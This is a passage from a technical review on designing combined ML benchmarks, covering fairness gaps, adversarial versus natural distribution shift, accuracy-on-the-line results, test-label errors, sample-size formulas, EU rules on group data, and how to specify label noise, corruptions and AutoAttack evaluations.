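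On the mortgage data, a model's accuracy reveals little about the gap between groups. Gradient boosting had a disparate impact of 0.95, while logistic regression had 0.25, which means it approved Black applicants at a quarter of the White rate. The ratio for the lenders' own decisions was 0.91. Lenders had approved 93.6% of the applications used for training and testing, and only 6.2% of the applicants were Black. A model that approved everyone would therefore be 93.6% accurate, and one that approved every White applicant and rejected every Black applicant would still be about 89% accurate. On a bank's marketing data, two types of model disadvantaged younger people and the other two disadvantaged older people.

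Singh and colleagues also tried to close the gaps by reweighing the training data, so that some combinations of group and outcome counted for more. This brought the approval rates closer together but tended to make the models easier to attack, sometimes much easier. Fairness also got much worse under shift. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each run attacked only 20 records and one of the shifted tables held 37 people. Still, the results don't support skipping the later fairness tests when a model is fair on clean data.

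### Resistance to attack and to natural shift

The largest direct comparison of attacks and shifts covered here is ARES-Bench, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They tested 55 ImageNet models against several attacks and on seven shifted datasets. Their main finding is that, for a given architecture, adversarial training improves resistance to attack but usually lowers accuracy under shift.

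The first two columns below show this for ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network. It reached 60.1% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 with adversarial training. The last column shows an older network with ordinary training. All values are percentage accuracies except those for ImageNet-C, which are 100 minus the mean corruption error.

| Test | ConvNeXt-L, ordinary training | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | ResNet-152, ordinary training |
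|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 84.3 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| ObjectNet (odd backgrounds and angles) | 27.1 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet-V (difficult viewpoints) | 22.0 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen to be hard) | 41.3 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 55.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 53.5 | 59.4 | 40.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (artificially restyled pictures) | 23.9 | 25.2 | 10.3 |
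| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 40.1 | 45.1 | 27.9 |

Adversarial training hurt ConvNeXt-L on four of the shifted datasets and helped on the three where the style of the picture changes. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that adversarially trained models rely more on overall shape and less on fine texture, which helps them recognize a drawing of a dog but not a dog seen from an odd angle.

The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L has almost the same clean accuracy as ResNet-152, but it does better on five of the seven shifted datasets and only about two points worse on the other two. The architectures differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. It does show that an attack-resistant model can look weak or strong under shift depending on which model it is compared with. The trade-off also doesn't hold for every architecture. Adversarial training slightly raised the average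 accuracy of the smaller versions of ViT, a standard transformer for images, over the clean and shifted datasets.

Even one attack result may not predict another. Liu and colleagues tested two ResNet-152 models, one trained against attacks of 4/255 and the other against attacks of 16/255. At a test budget of 4/255 the first was ahead, by 46.7% to 41.0%, but at 8/255 the second was ahead. But models that resisted attacks computed on themselves generally also resisted attacks computed on other models, and the ranking of models stayed much the same from mild to severe corruption.

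### Accuracy on the line

The best case for skipping tests comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its clean accuracy. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$ was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a remade CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for 219 models on a remade ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for 162 models on FMoW. Training longer, adding data from the same population or changing settings only moved a model along the line.

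The line is straight only after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Write $\Phi$ for that area, so that $\Phi(0)=50\%$, $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ and $\Phi(2)=97.7\%$. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are again the familiar and shifted populations, and $a$ and $b$ come from a set of reference models.

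A model's effective robustness is its distance above this line, or how much better it does under shift than its clean accuracy predicts. Suppose $a=-0.5$ and $b=1$. A model with 84.1% clean accuracy sits at 1 on the transformed scale, so the line predicts 0.5, or 69.1%, under shift. If the model scores 75%, its effective robustness is 5.9 points. A second model with 97.7% clean accuracy sits at 2, so the line predicts 1.5, or 93.3%. If it scores 93.3%, its effective robustness is zero, although it is far more accurate than the first model on the shifted data. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a training method helps with shift in particular, but a poor basis for choosing a model to deploy.

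The line also explains how Corso and colleagues could find weak correlations. They saw the same linear trends on iWildCam and FMoW when they plotted plain accuracies, but their ratio removed most of the shared part.

An evaluator needs labelled shifted data for the reference models to fit the line, but a related method works without those labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues showed in 2022 that when accuracy follows a line, agreement (how often two neural networks give the same answer) also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can therefore measure agreement on unlabelled pictures from a new hospital, fit the agreement line, and use it to estimate accuracy there.

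### Where the line fails

On Camelyon17, no line usefully predicts a model's accuracy at the new hospital from its accuracy at the familiar ones. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. On CIFAR-10, the linear fit depended on the corruption and was excellent for fog ($R^2$ of 0.990) but poor for Gaussian noise (0.44).

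Their theory partly explains this by modelling two classes as clouds of points around opposite centres. The shift multiplies the distance to the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of the clouds by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier, the accuracies then follow a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the deviations from it shrink as the number of dimensions grows. This works because the random direction is independent of the classifier. An adversary picks the direction after studying the classifier, so the argument fails, and models with equal clean accuracy can have very different robust accuracy. The theory also requires the noise to have the same structure as the data. When Miller and colleagues replaced ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that varied across pixels as CIFAR-10 images do, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

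Sometimes the relation reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks trained on Camelyon17, with different random starts and for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The effect was small, but it became obvious when they added a training method that forces models to rely on different features. They also found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets, this time with standard training methods.

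A reversal can happen when a shortcut helps on familiar data but misleads elsewhere. For example, a background may usually appear with one class in training and with another in use. Teney and colleagues also explain why others missed such reversals. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes through the data, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Because of these reversals, a developer who picks the version with the best clean accuracy, as is common, may discard the version that works best at the new hospital.

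Label noise can also cause a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tests models on handwritten digits whose colour partly gives away the label. When few training labels were wrong, models with better accuracy on familiar data also did better under shift, but when many were wrong, they did worse. Stopping training before the models had fitted all the wrong labels kept the relation positive. A line fitted to models trained on clean labels may therefore fail to predict accuracy under shift for models trained the same way on noisy labels.

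The label-free method also fails when models rely on shortcuts. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared accuracy between subpopulations and found a moon-shaped curve instead of a line. Agreement followed a similar curve but lay above the accuracy curve, so an evaluator who relied on agreement would overestimate a subpopulation's accuracy.

### Large pretrained models

As with ImageNet-C, the training data of a model pretrained on the web may already include the supposed shift, so the older results need not apply to that model. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, found that a large CLIP model kept 94% of its ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts such as sketches and unusual objects, but only 68% under artificial ones such as blur and static. A large EfficientNet, trained without captions, kept 81% and 82%. CLIP kept more of its accuracy than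 EfficientNet under natural shifts but less under artificial ones, so neither result can substitute for the other.

More recent work makes the line look less reassuring. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears on many popular benchmarks because their test sets lack shifts that make shortcuts harmful. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for examples on which models with higher clean accuracy do worse. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the test set. Such a search will find some subsets by chance, but subsets that large, whose examples also share recognisable content, are harder to explain that way. If such a subset coincided with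 a group of patients, an upgrade that improved average accuracy would be less accurate for that group.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a language model's success on one shift predicts its success on another. They fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge how two sentences relate logically, such as whether one follows from the other. At many points during training, they measured accuracy on familiar data and on seven shifted test sets. They then removed the part of each shifted accuracy that was predicted by accuracy on familiar data, which leaves something close to effective robustness, and correlated the remainders between test sets.

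No stable pattern emerged. The same two test sets could have a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and larger models were no more consistent. The plain accuracies are just as uneven:

| Test set (training on SNLI) | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, familiar data | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
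| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so OPT learned nothing useful for PAWS. These models are well behind current ones, and they learned the task from only 128 examples, so the exact correlations may differ for newer models or larger training sets. But if a benchmark had used a single shifted test set, its ranking of the two models would have depended on which set its designers picked.

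*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It tests nine training methods on six datasets and evaluates the methods on corruption, missing inputs and trustworthiness separately from distribution shift.

### Which tests a benchmark can save

The benchmark needs to test every model against attacks separately. Clean accuracy doesn't predict robust accuracy, the theory behind the line excludes adversaries, and the effect of adversarial training on shift changes with the dataset and architecture. The test should cover several attack budgets, because rankings can change between them. If a model does well against attacks computed on itself, it is reasonable to spend less effort testing it against attacks computed on other models.

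The benchmark also needs to measure group gaps directly under every condition, which takes little extra work if the data include group labels. Testing label noise takes a lot of resources, but these studies provide no substitute for it. Two or three severities of each type of corruption may be enough, but each type needs its own test.

Accuracy under natural shift is the best result to estimate from clean accuracy. If a varied set of reference models falls close to a line on a particular shift, a similar new model's clean accuracy gives a good first estimate of its accuracy under that shift. The evaluator should still check the estimate on a labelled sample, and 400 examples are enough to measure an accuracy of about 70% to within 4.5 points. A model pretrained on different data from the reference models needs the full test, because it may follow a different line. On iWildCam, Miller and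 colleagues had to fit separate lines for models pretrained on ImageNet and models trained from scratch, with $R^2$ of 0.88 for the pretrained models and only 0.54 for the others.

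## Choosing tasks and data that can carry every test

A combined benchmark runs its noise, shift and attack tests on the same task and splits every result by group, so its data have to suit all of these tests. No widely used dataset does, so organisers have to decide which shortcomings they can repair and which they can accept.

### What the data must offer

The test labels have to be right, because the benchmark counts every disagreement with them as a model's mistake. Real human labeling mistakes in the training data are useful if the dataset records both the original and corrected labels. The evaluator can then train a model on each version and measure how much the errors hurt performance.

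Each example also needs a record of where, when and with what equipment it was collected, so that an evaluator can hold out a hospital or a year. The training data should cover several sites or years, since some methods learn by comparing populations. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) added wrong labels to 15 tables of health, financial and social data, and could not train such methods on six of them.

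Group attributes should describe the people whom the model's decisions affect, and they need to be accurate. Wrong tags can look harmless if the evaluator checks only the ranking of models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that with 30% of the subject tags on test questions altered at random, model rankings within subjects still had an average correlation of 0.956 with the originals. A group gap is more fragile. If a random share $e$ of the people in two equally large groups carry the other group's tag, then

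$$\text{measured gap}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gap}$$

With 30% of the tags wrong, a gap of 10 points looks like 4.

Finally, organisers and developers have to agree on which changes to an input leave the right answer unchanged, because both attacks and corruptions must stay within those limits. Small pixel budgets work for ordinary photographs, but some classes differ very subtly. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures and found that one labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake. They confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Blur that leaves a dog recognisable could erase the difference between those two snakes. A sensible check is to show experts a sample of altered inputs and drop any severity at which they stop giving the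 original answer. Text needs this check even more, because an edit as small as deleting "not" can reverse the meaning.

### Collecting group data lawfully

European law treats race, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data. Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows companies that provide or deploy AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect the data, give no other party access, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

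Until July 2026, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to other AI systems and models, partly because biased tools, such as those that assess permit applications, can shut some groups out of public services. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to relax the strict necessity test, but the legislators kept it.

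A benchmark that anyone can download can't rely on Article 4a, because publishing the data gives other parties access to it. Organisers could use anonymised records, such as public census samples, or ask people for explicit consent to publication. They could instead keep the attributes on their own servers and return only the results for each group. That limits access, but an independent organiser would still need a legal basis for holding the data, and Article 4a is written for companies checking their own systems.

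### Checking the candidates

The table below lists checks for the usual candidates and three newer ones. Fitzpatrick17k is the skin image dataset in which the CleanPatrick project found many wrong labels, and ReImageNet is the relabelled ImageNet from Volkov and colleagues. In the table, "Pixels" means small pixel changes are a reasonable starting point, subject to the expert check.

| Dataset | Test labels | Record of real label errors | Metadata for real shifts | Groups of people | Changes that keep the answer |
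|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | Annotators' judgements, some subjective | No | No | Apparent sex and youth | Pixels |
| Folktables (records from the American Community Survey, ACS) | People's own answers | No | State and year | Race, sex, age, disability | Not agreed |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour outlines by pathologists | No | Hospital and slide | No | Pixels |
| iWildCam | Annotators' identifications | No | Camera and date | No | Pixels |
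| FMoW | Annotators' checks | No | Region and date | World regions only | Pixels |
| CivilComments | Votes of about ten raters | Disagreement between raters only | News site and date | Groups the comment mentions | Not agreed |
| Fitzpatrick17k | About a third wrong before correction | Yes | Source atlas only | Skin tone, judged from the picture | Pixels |
| Tables used by Jackson and colleagues | Survey answers and official records | No, errors added artificially | Yes, different for each table | Race, age, poverty and others | Not agreed |
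| ReImageNet | Trained annotators | Yes | No | No | Pixels |

Corso and colleagues used Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW, which have no attributes of individual people, so adding fairness to their study would take new data as well as a new metric. CivilComments labels the groups that a comment mentions. Researchers can use it to test whether a model flags harmless comments about Muslims too often, but not whether the model treats Muslim writers worse than others. CelebA is popular in fairness research, but it is of little use for the other tests, and its subjects did not agree to appear in it.

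Organisers can run all four tests on one dataset that supports each moderately well, or assemble a suite in which each dataset supports one test well. The suite gives better evidence about each threat separately. However, it can't show how threats interact, because no example combines two of them, and it can't measure gaps between groups under most conditions. A network trained on tissue slides can't classify comments, so a suite also compares training methods rather than finished models. Averaging its results requires choosing how to weight quite different tasks.

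It is better to build two or three core tasks that support every test, and to use specialist datasets as checks. The ACS records are the best existing core. They already include groups, states and years, and organisers can add artificial label errors and write rules for attacks. A second core task could use new skin images from several clinics, with biopsy results as labels and skin tone recorded in the clinic with the patient's consent. Organisers could then use Camelyon17 to check whether a method that works on skin images from a new clinic also works on slides from a new hospital.

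### How many examples each group needs

Suppose a model has accuracy $p$ and the evaluator wants a 95% interval of plus or minus $d$. If the examples are independent, the number required is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within ±2 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 865 test examples per cell, meaning one group at one site. Four groups across five sites make 20 cells, or 17,300 test examples. Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 pictures, so it would be too small even if every picture went into the test set.

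Rare groups determine how much data organisers must collect. If a group makes up 2% of a clinic's patients and organisers take patients as they come, they need about 43,000 patients to find 865 from that group. Collecting extra examples from rare groups is much cheaper, but the evaluator then has to weight them properly in any overall average.

Measuring an accuracy gap between two groups takes more data than measuring a single accuracy, because the uncertainty in both groups counts. To estimate a gap to within 2 points, the evaluator needs about 1,730 examples in each group. Testing whether the gap is larger at one hospital than at another involves four accuracies, so the same precision takes about 3,460 examples for each group at each hospital. Tests of blur and static need fewer examples, because the evaluator can compare the same pictures before and after the change.

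These figures also hold only if accuracy stays near 90%. If an attack cuts it to 50%, the same 865 examples give an interval of ±3.3 points.

Only positive cases count toward a detection rate. In the GPT-5.2 evaluation described earlier, each skin-tone class had 48 melanomas, and the detection rates of 83% and 38% differ by 46 points, with an interval of about ±17 points. The sample was large enough to reveal a gap of that size but would probably have missed one of 10 points. These two classes had the highest and lowest rates of the five, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate the difference.

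Examples from the same source are rarely independent. Camelyon17 has hundreds of thousands of tissue patches, but they come from 50 slides, ten from each hospital. If the evaluator takes $m$ patches from each slide, and a model's successes within a slide have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.05, 870 patches from ten slides give only about as much information as 164 independent ones, and the interval at 90% accuracy widens from ±2 to ±4.6 points. Even an unlimited number of patches from those ten slides would be equivalent to only 200 independent ones. Reaching ±2 points would take about 53 slides per hospital at 87 patches each. The same problem arises with several pictures of one patient or a burst of frames from one wildlife camera, so organisers should count patients, slides or cameras before counting files.

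### Errors in test labels

Wrong test labels lower measured accuracy, and they affect some models more than others. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and asked five online workers about each example they checked. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled examples alone, larger models did better than smaller ones by the original labels and worse by the corrected ones, because they had partly learned the labellers' systematic mistakes.

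This can reverse a ranking if wrong labels are common enough. Let $c$ be a model's accuracy on examples whose original label was right, $m$ its accuracy by corrected labels on those whose original label was wrong, and $w$ the share of wrong labels. Its corrected accuracy is

$$A=(1-w)\,c+w\,m$$

If one model leads by $\Delta c$ on correctly labelled examples and trails by $\Delta m$ on mislabelled ones, it loses its overall lead once the mislabelled share $w$ exceeds $\Delta c/(\Delta c+\Delta m)$. Volkov and colleagues report accuracies on ImageNet pictures with one valid label. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, gets 96.9% right where the old label was correct and 35.6% where it was wrong. SigLIP2-g, trained on pictures and text, gets 94.2% and 42.6%. SigLIP2-g would overtake EVA-02 if more than 28% of the old labels were wrong, but only 9% are.

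Models with closer scores did change places. On all pictures that contain an ImageNet class, the image model DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh of ten models under the new labels, and SigLIP2 rose from sixth to fourth. Some of this reordering comes from more lenient scoring, because a third of the pictures show objects from several classes and any of them counts as correct under the new labels. About 12% of the old labels were wrong, twice Northcutt and colleagues' figure for ImageNet. The difference is plausible because they checked only the labels their algorithm had flagged.

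The strongest example of annotation errors changing rankings comes from turning questions into database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of an official sample from BIRD, a popular benchmark for this task. They then corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and rescored 16 AI agents. One agent rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and others moved by up to nine places. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32. The choice of examples is unlikely to explain the change, because the ranking on the same 100 examples before correction had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. Still, with 100 examples, each is worth a full percentage point, so closely matched agents can change places over one or two answers.

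Hiding a test set doesn't correct errors in its labels. *SALUS* (2026) reports that BIRD systems with statistically indistinguishable scores on the public set kept their order on the hidden set more often than chance would predict. Shared annotation errors could cause this, but so could real differences between systems that are too small to detect on the public set.

Label errors can also make a model appear less accurate for one group when its true error is the same for both. Suppose a model has a true error of 10% for each of two groups on a two-class task, and random flips affect 2% of the first group's test labels and 12% of the second's. By the formula for disagreement given earlier, the measured errors are 11.6% and 19.6%, a gap of 8 points that comes entirely from the labels. An audit of test labels therefore needs to estimate a separate label error rate for each group, with enough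 relabelled examples in each to do so.

Label errors also affect tests of distribution shift. Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in six test sets that use ImageNet's classes with other pictures. They took the pictures on which two very different models agreed and counted how often the dataset's label contradicted both. The rates were 1.7 to 5.8 times those on ImageNet, so worse labels probably explain part of the accuracy that models seem to lose on these sets. These multiples are reliable only if the two models agree on a wrong answer equally often in ImageNet and in the other sets. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which has the highest multiple, because its builders chose pictures that a model had failed on. In Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one person labeled 200 ImageNet-A pictures without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 clear cases, 10% had wrong labels in the dataset,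 compared with 6.5% for the same classes in ImageNet.

Guo's main finding is that a common way to make a test harder, keeping only the examples that current models fail, also concentrates labelling errors, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found that 61% of the pictures they all got wrong had a wrong label, against 11.1% overall. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test set built this way, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

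Correcting ImageNet-Hard moved the top ten models by at most two places, but it changed a conclusion about robustness. For 22 models that learned from pictures and text, effective robustness went from −3.7 points to +2.1. On the ImageNet half of the test, which people had relabelled, the figure stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4. The corrections to the other half came from two AI models. A hard test can have good labels. Guo found 444 difficult ImageNet pictures whose labels two separate relabelling projects had confirmed, and models that had played no part in selecting them got 44% right.

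Relabelling well takes people as well as models. Guo's two AI judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels in some samples, but in ImageNet-A they found only 7% of those that the human annotator found. Volkov and colleagues recommend trained annotators who can see anonymous model predictions, and a lead annotator who revises the guidelines as odd cases turn up. In an earlier test by the same group, annotators who reviewed their disagreements with OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. A benchmark should not rank the models that suggested its labels, because any mistakes they share with the labels would count as correct answers.

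### Synthetic and natural data

Synthetic data can fill several of the gaps in the candidate table. The organiser knows the true labels of artificially altered records, controls the strength of each problem and can make more examples for rare groups. For example, Lee and colleagues added an artificial shortcut column to their tables and used six settings in which it matched the right answer in 60% to 100% of training records. Real hospital data does not provide this controlled variation, which lets an evaluator find out how reliable a shortcut has to be before a model starts to depend on it.

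A synthetic problem contains only what its designer thought of. Jackson and colleagues tried to limit this weakness by basing their biased label errors on research into real disparities. In their hypertension data, for example, they changed some positive labels to negative only for people in poverty, because poor access to health care can leave the condition undiagnosed. That is more realistic than random flips, but it leaves out any errors that depend on the clinic, the doctor or the patient's other illnesses.

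Someone has to check generated pictures too, because the requested class is the wrong label if the image generator draws a different object.

Synthetic data are best for measuring how performance falls as conditions get worse, but claims about new hospitals or real groups need natural data. Where a dataset has both original and corrected labels, organisers should compare training methods on the real label errors and on artificial errors at the same rate. If the methods rank in the same order on both, organisers can use artificial errors at other rates with more confidence.

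### What counts as shift for a pretrained model

The training population $P$ is clear for a network trained from scratch on slides from three hospitals. But if a model was pretrained on much of the web and then fine-tuned on those slides, $P$ could refer to either the pretraining data or the slides, and the "new" hospital may be new only relative to the slides.

Pretraining data can overlap with the test set in different ways. It may contain the test pictures themselves, possibly with their labels, so a good score may partly reflect memory. It may contain other slides from the same hospital, or just many slides with similar stains. Most of the older datasets in the table have been public for years, and CelebA's photographs came from the web. Searching for copies finds only the first kind of overlap, and outsiders can rarely search because few developers publish their pretraining data.

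Organisers can still define $P$ as the fine-tuning data they supply. The loss of accuracy from $P$ to the test population $Q$ is then meaningful for a hospital that wants to use the model, since its patients benefit from good results whatever the cause, but it isn't evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar data. Testing that requires examples collected after the model's pretraining ended, or private ones that never appeared online. The ACS is useful here because each survey year provides new records with the same questions and groups. For each model and test set, the benchmark should list whether overlap with the pretraining data is known, ruled out or unknown, and it should exclude models with unknown overlap from any ranking of robustness to unfamiliar data.

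General-purpose pretrained models can also be at a disadvantage. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the old ImageNet labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02 gained 0.05. A classifier trained on ImageNet has learned how its images were labelled, including some of the mistakes, whereas a general-purpose model has not. The labels in even the ordinary test set are therefore shifted for the general-purpose model. Organisers can reduce the disadvantage by giving every model the same written class definitions, and by reporting models trained on the benchmark's own data separately from the rest.

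## Specifying each threat and its strength

Two laboratories that both test "20% label noise" on a ten-class dataset may run different tests. One may draw each replacement label from all ten classes, and the other only from the nine wrong ones. In the first laboratory, about a tenth of the replacements are correct, so the real error rate is about 18%. "Moderate blur" and "a small attack" are even less specific. Benchmark designers should therefore write a specification for each threat and, where possible, publish the altered data or the code that produces it.

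### Label noise

The usual specification for label noise is a noise transition matrix $N$, whose entries give the chance that an example of true class $i$ ends up with the recorded label $j$:

$$N_{ij}=\Pr(\tilde{y}=j\mid y=i)$$

Each row adds up to 1. Here is an invented example for three kinds of skin lesion, where keratoses are harmless scaly growths:

| True class | Recorded as melanoma | Recorded as mole | Recorded as keratosis |
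|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Mole | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Keratosis | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Suppose the training set has 100 melanomas, 800 moles and 100 keratoses. On average, 20 melanomas, 40 moles and 15 keratoses get a wrong label, so the flip rate $\eta$ is 7.5%. Of the 117 images recorded as melanoma, 37 (32%) are moles or keratoses. The same matrix would give a different flip rate in a clinic with more melanomas, so the specification has to include the class proportions.

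Uniform noise gives every class the same chance of a wrong label and spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. At 7.5%, every diagonal entry would be 0.925 and every other entry 0.0375, and seven or eight melanomas would be mislabeled instead of 20. The noise in the table is class-dependent, because the rows differ. Input-dependent noise also varies within a class. For example, doctors may miss small, pale melanomas far more often than large, dark ones. The label errors that Jackson and colleagues added only for people in poverty are also input-dependent. A matrix can record only the average rate of such errors, not which inputs they affect. This matters because a model can learn systematic errors as if they were a real pattern, whereas random ones tend to cancel out.

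For input-dependent noise, organisers should publish the rule that produced the errors or the list of noisy labels. They should publish several random draws for every type of noise, since different draws at the same rate can change a model's predictions. If errors are more common for some groups of people, each group needs its own matrix. The specification should also say whether the validation labels, which developers use to choose settings, are noisy, because clean ones make the task much easier.

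### Corruption and distribution shift

A benchmark should specify the type and severity of each corruption, and define severity as a measurable quantity. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, add Gaussian noise to images of handwritten digits at ten levels. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the noise rises by 0.08 per level, and any value outside the range moves to the nearest end. Level 4 therefore means a standard deviation of 0.32. The level number alone would not be enough to reproduce the noise. The benchmark should also specify whether the software applies each corruption before or after resizing the image, because the same blur destroys more detail in a smaller image.

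For some types of damage, it is easier to share the pictures than the method for making them. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add snow, fog or a painting style gradually. The strength is a multiplier on a small add-on to the generator, so the number is meaningful only with that generator and add-on. The team released 192,168 pictures, covering 14 changes at five strengths along with unchanged versions.

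For a natural shift, the specification names the domains. With five hospitals it might read "train on 1 to 3, choose settings on 4, test on 5". It should also include the distance between the test and training domains and the organisers' method for measuring it. Dünkel and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of pictures. Pictures generated from plain text prompts had a distance of 33.8 from ImageNet. When the researchers tuned the prompts to imitate ImageNet, the distance fell to 27.1 and a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. However, a smaller distance doesn't always mean higher accuracy. A new stain on tissue slides, for example, could change the features a lot while leaving the tumours just as easy to recognise.

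Li, Hong and colleagues require only that the domains have an order from mild to strong. That works for noise levels and angles of rotation, but hospitals rarely have an obvious order. Organisers should therefore report a distance for each hospital and list the known differences in equipment, patients and disease rates. Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 did worse on real photographs of bad weather than on their generated images of it. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in quality and size, and describing the shift only as "rain" would leave out those differences.

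### Adversaries and AutoAttack

A specification for an adversary states knowledge, budget and goal. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, write the budget as a distance function $d$ and a threshold $\varepsilon$, which together define the allowed changes:

$$U(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}$$

On RobustBench, the adversary knows the whole model and succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. The dishonest dermatologist described earlier gains only if the model labels a harmless lesion malignant. Small differences in the perturbation limit also matter. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists models tested at 0.031 separately from those tested at 8/255 (about 0.0314).

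Even with a fixed budget, the result depends on how well the attack searches. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the model's loss changes with each pixel, moves the picture a step in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back inside $U(x)$ if necessary, and repeats. Croce and Hein identified two common reasons why it fails. The step size may be wrong for the model, and the usual loss gives a gradient of zero when the model is extremely confident. They designed AutoAttack to avoid both problems with settings that nobody has to tune. It estimates robust accuracy as follows:

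1. Classify the unaltered pictures. Those the model gets wrong count as failures.
2. Run Auto-PGD for 100 steps on the rest. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best picture so far.
3. Run Auto-PGD on the surviving pictures with a different loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
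4. Run FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces each of those nine classes. It succeeds if that change is within the budget.
5. Run Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the model's output scores, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.
6. Report the share of all pictures that survived every attack.

The loss in the third step is a targeted version of

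$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes a model look far more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged.

One CIFAR-10 model shows why the attacks need to differ. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. The two versions of Auto-PGD, each run alone, lowered this to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%, while FAB never fooled the model. Robust accuracy was 18.50% when an image counted as a failure if any attack succeeded. Across 49 models from published papers, AutoAttack found a robust accuracy below the published figure for 48, and by more than ten points for 13 of them.

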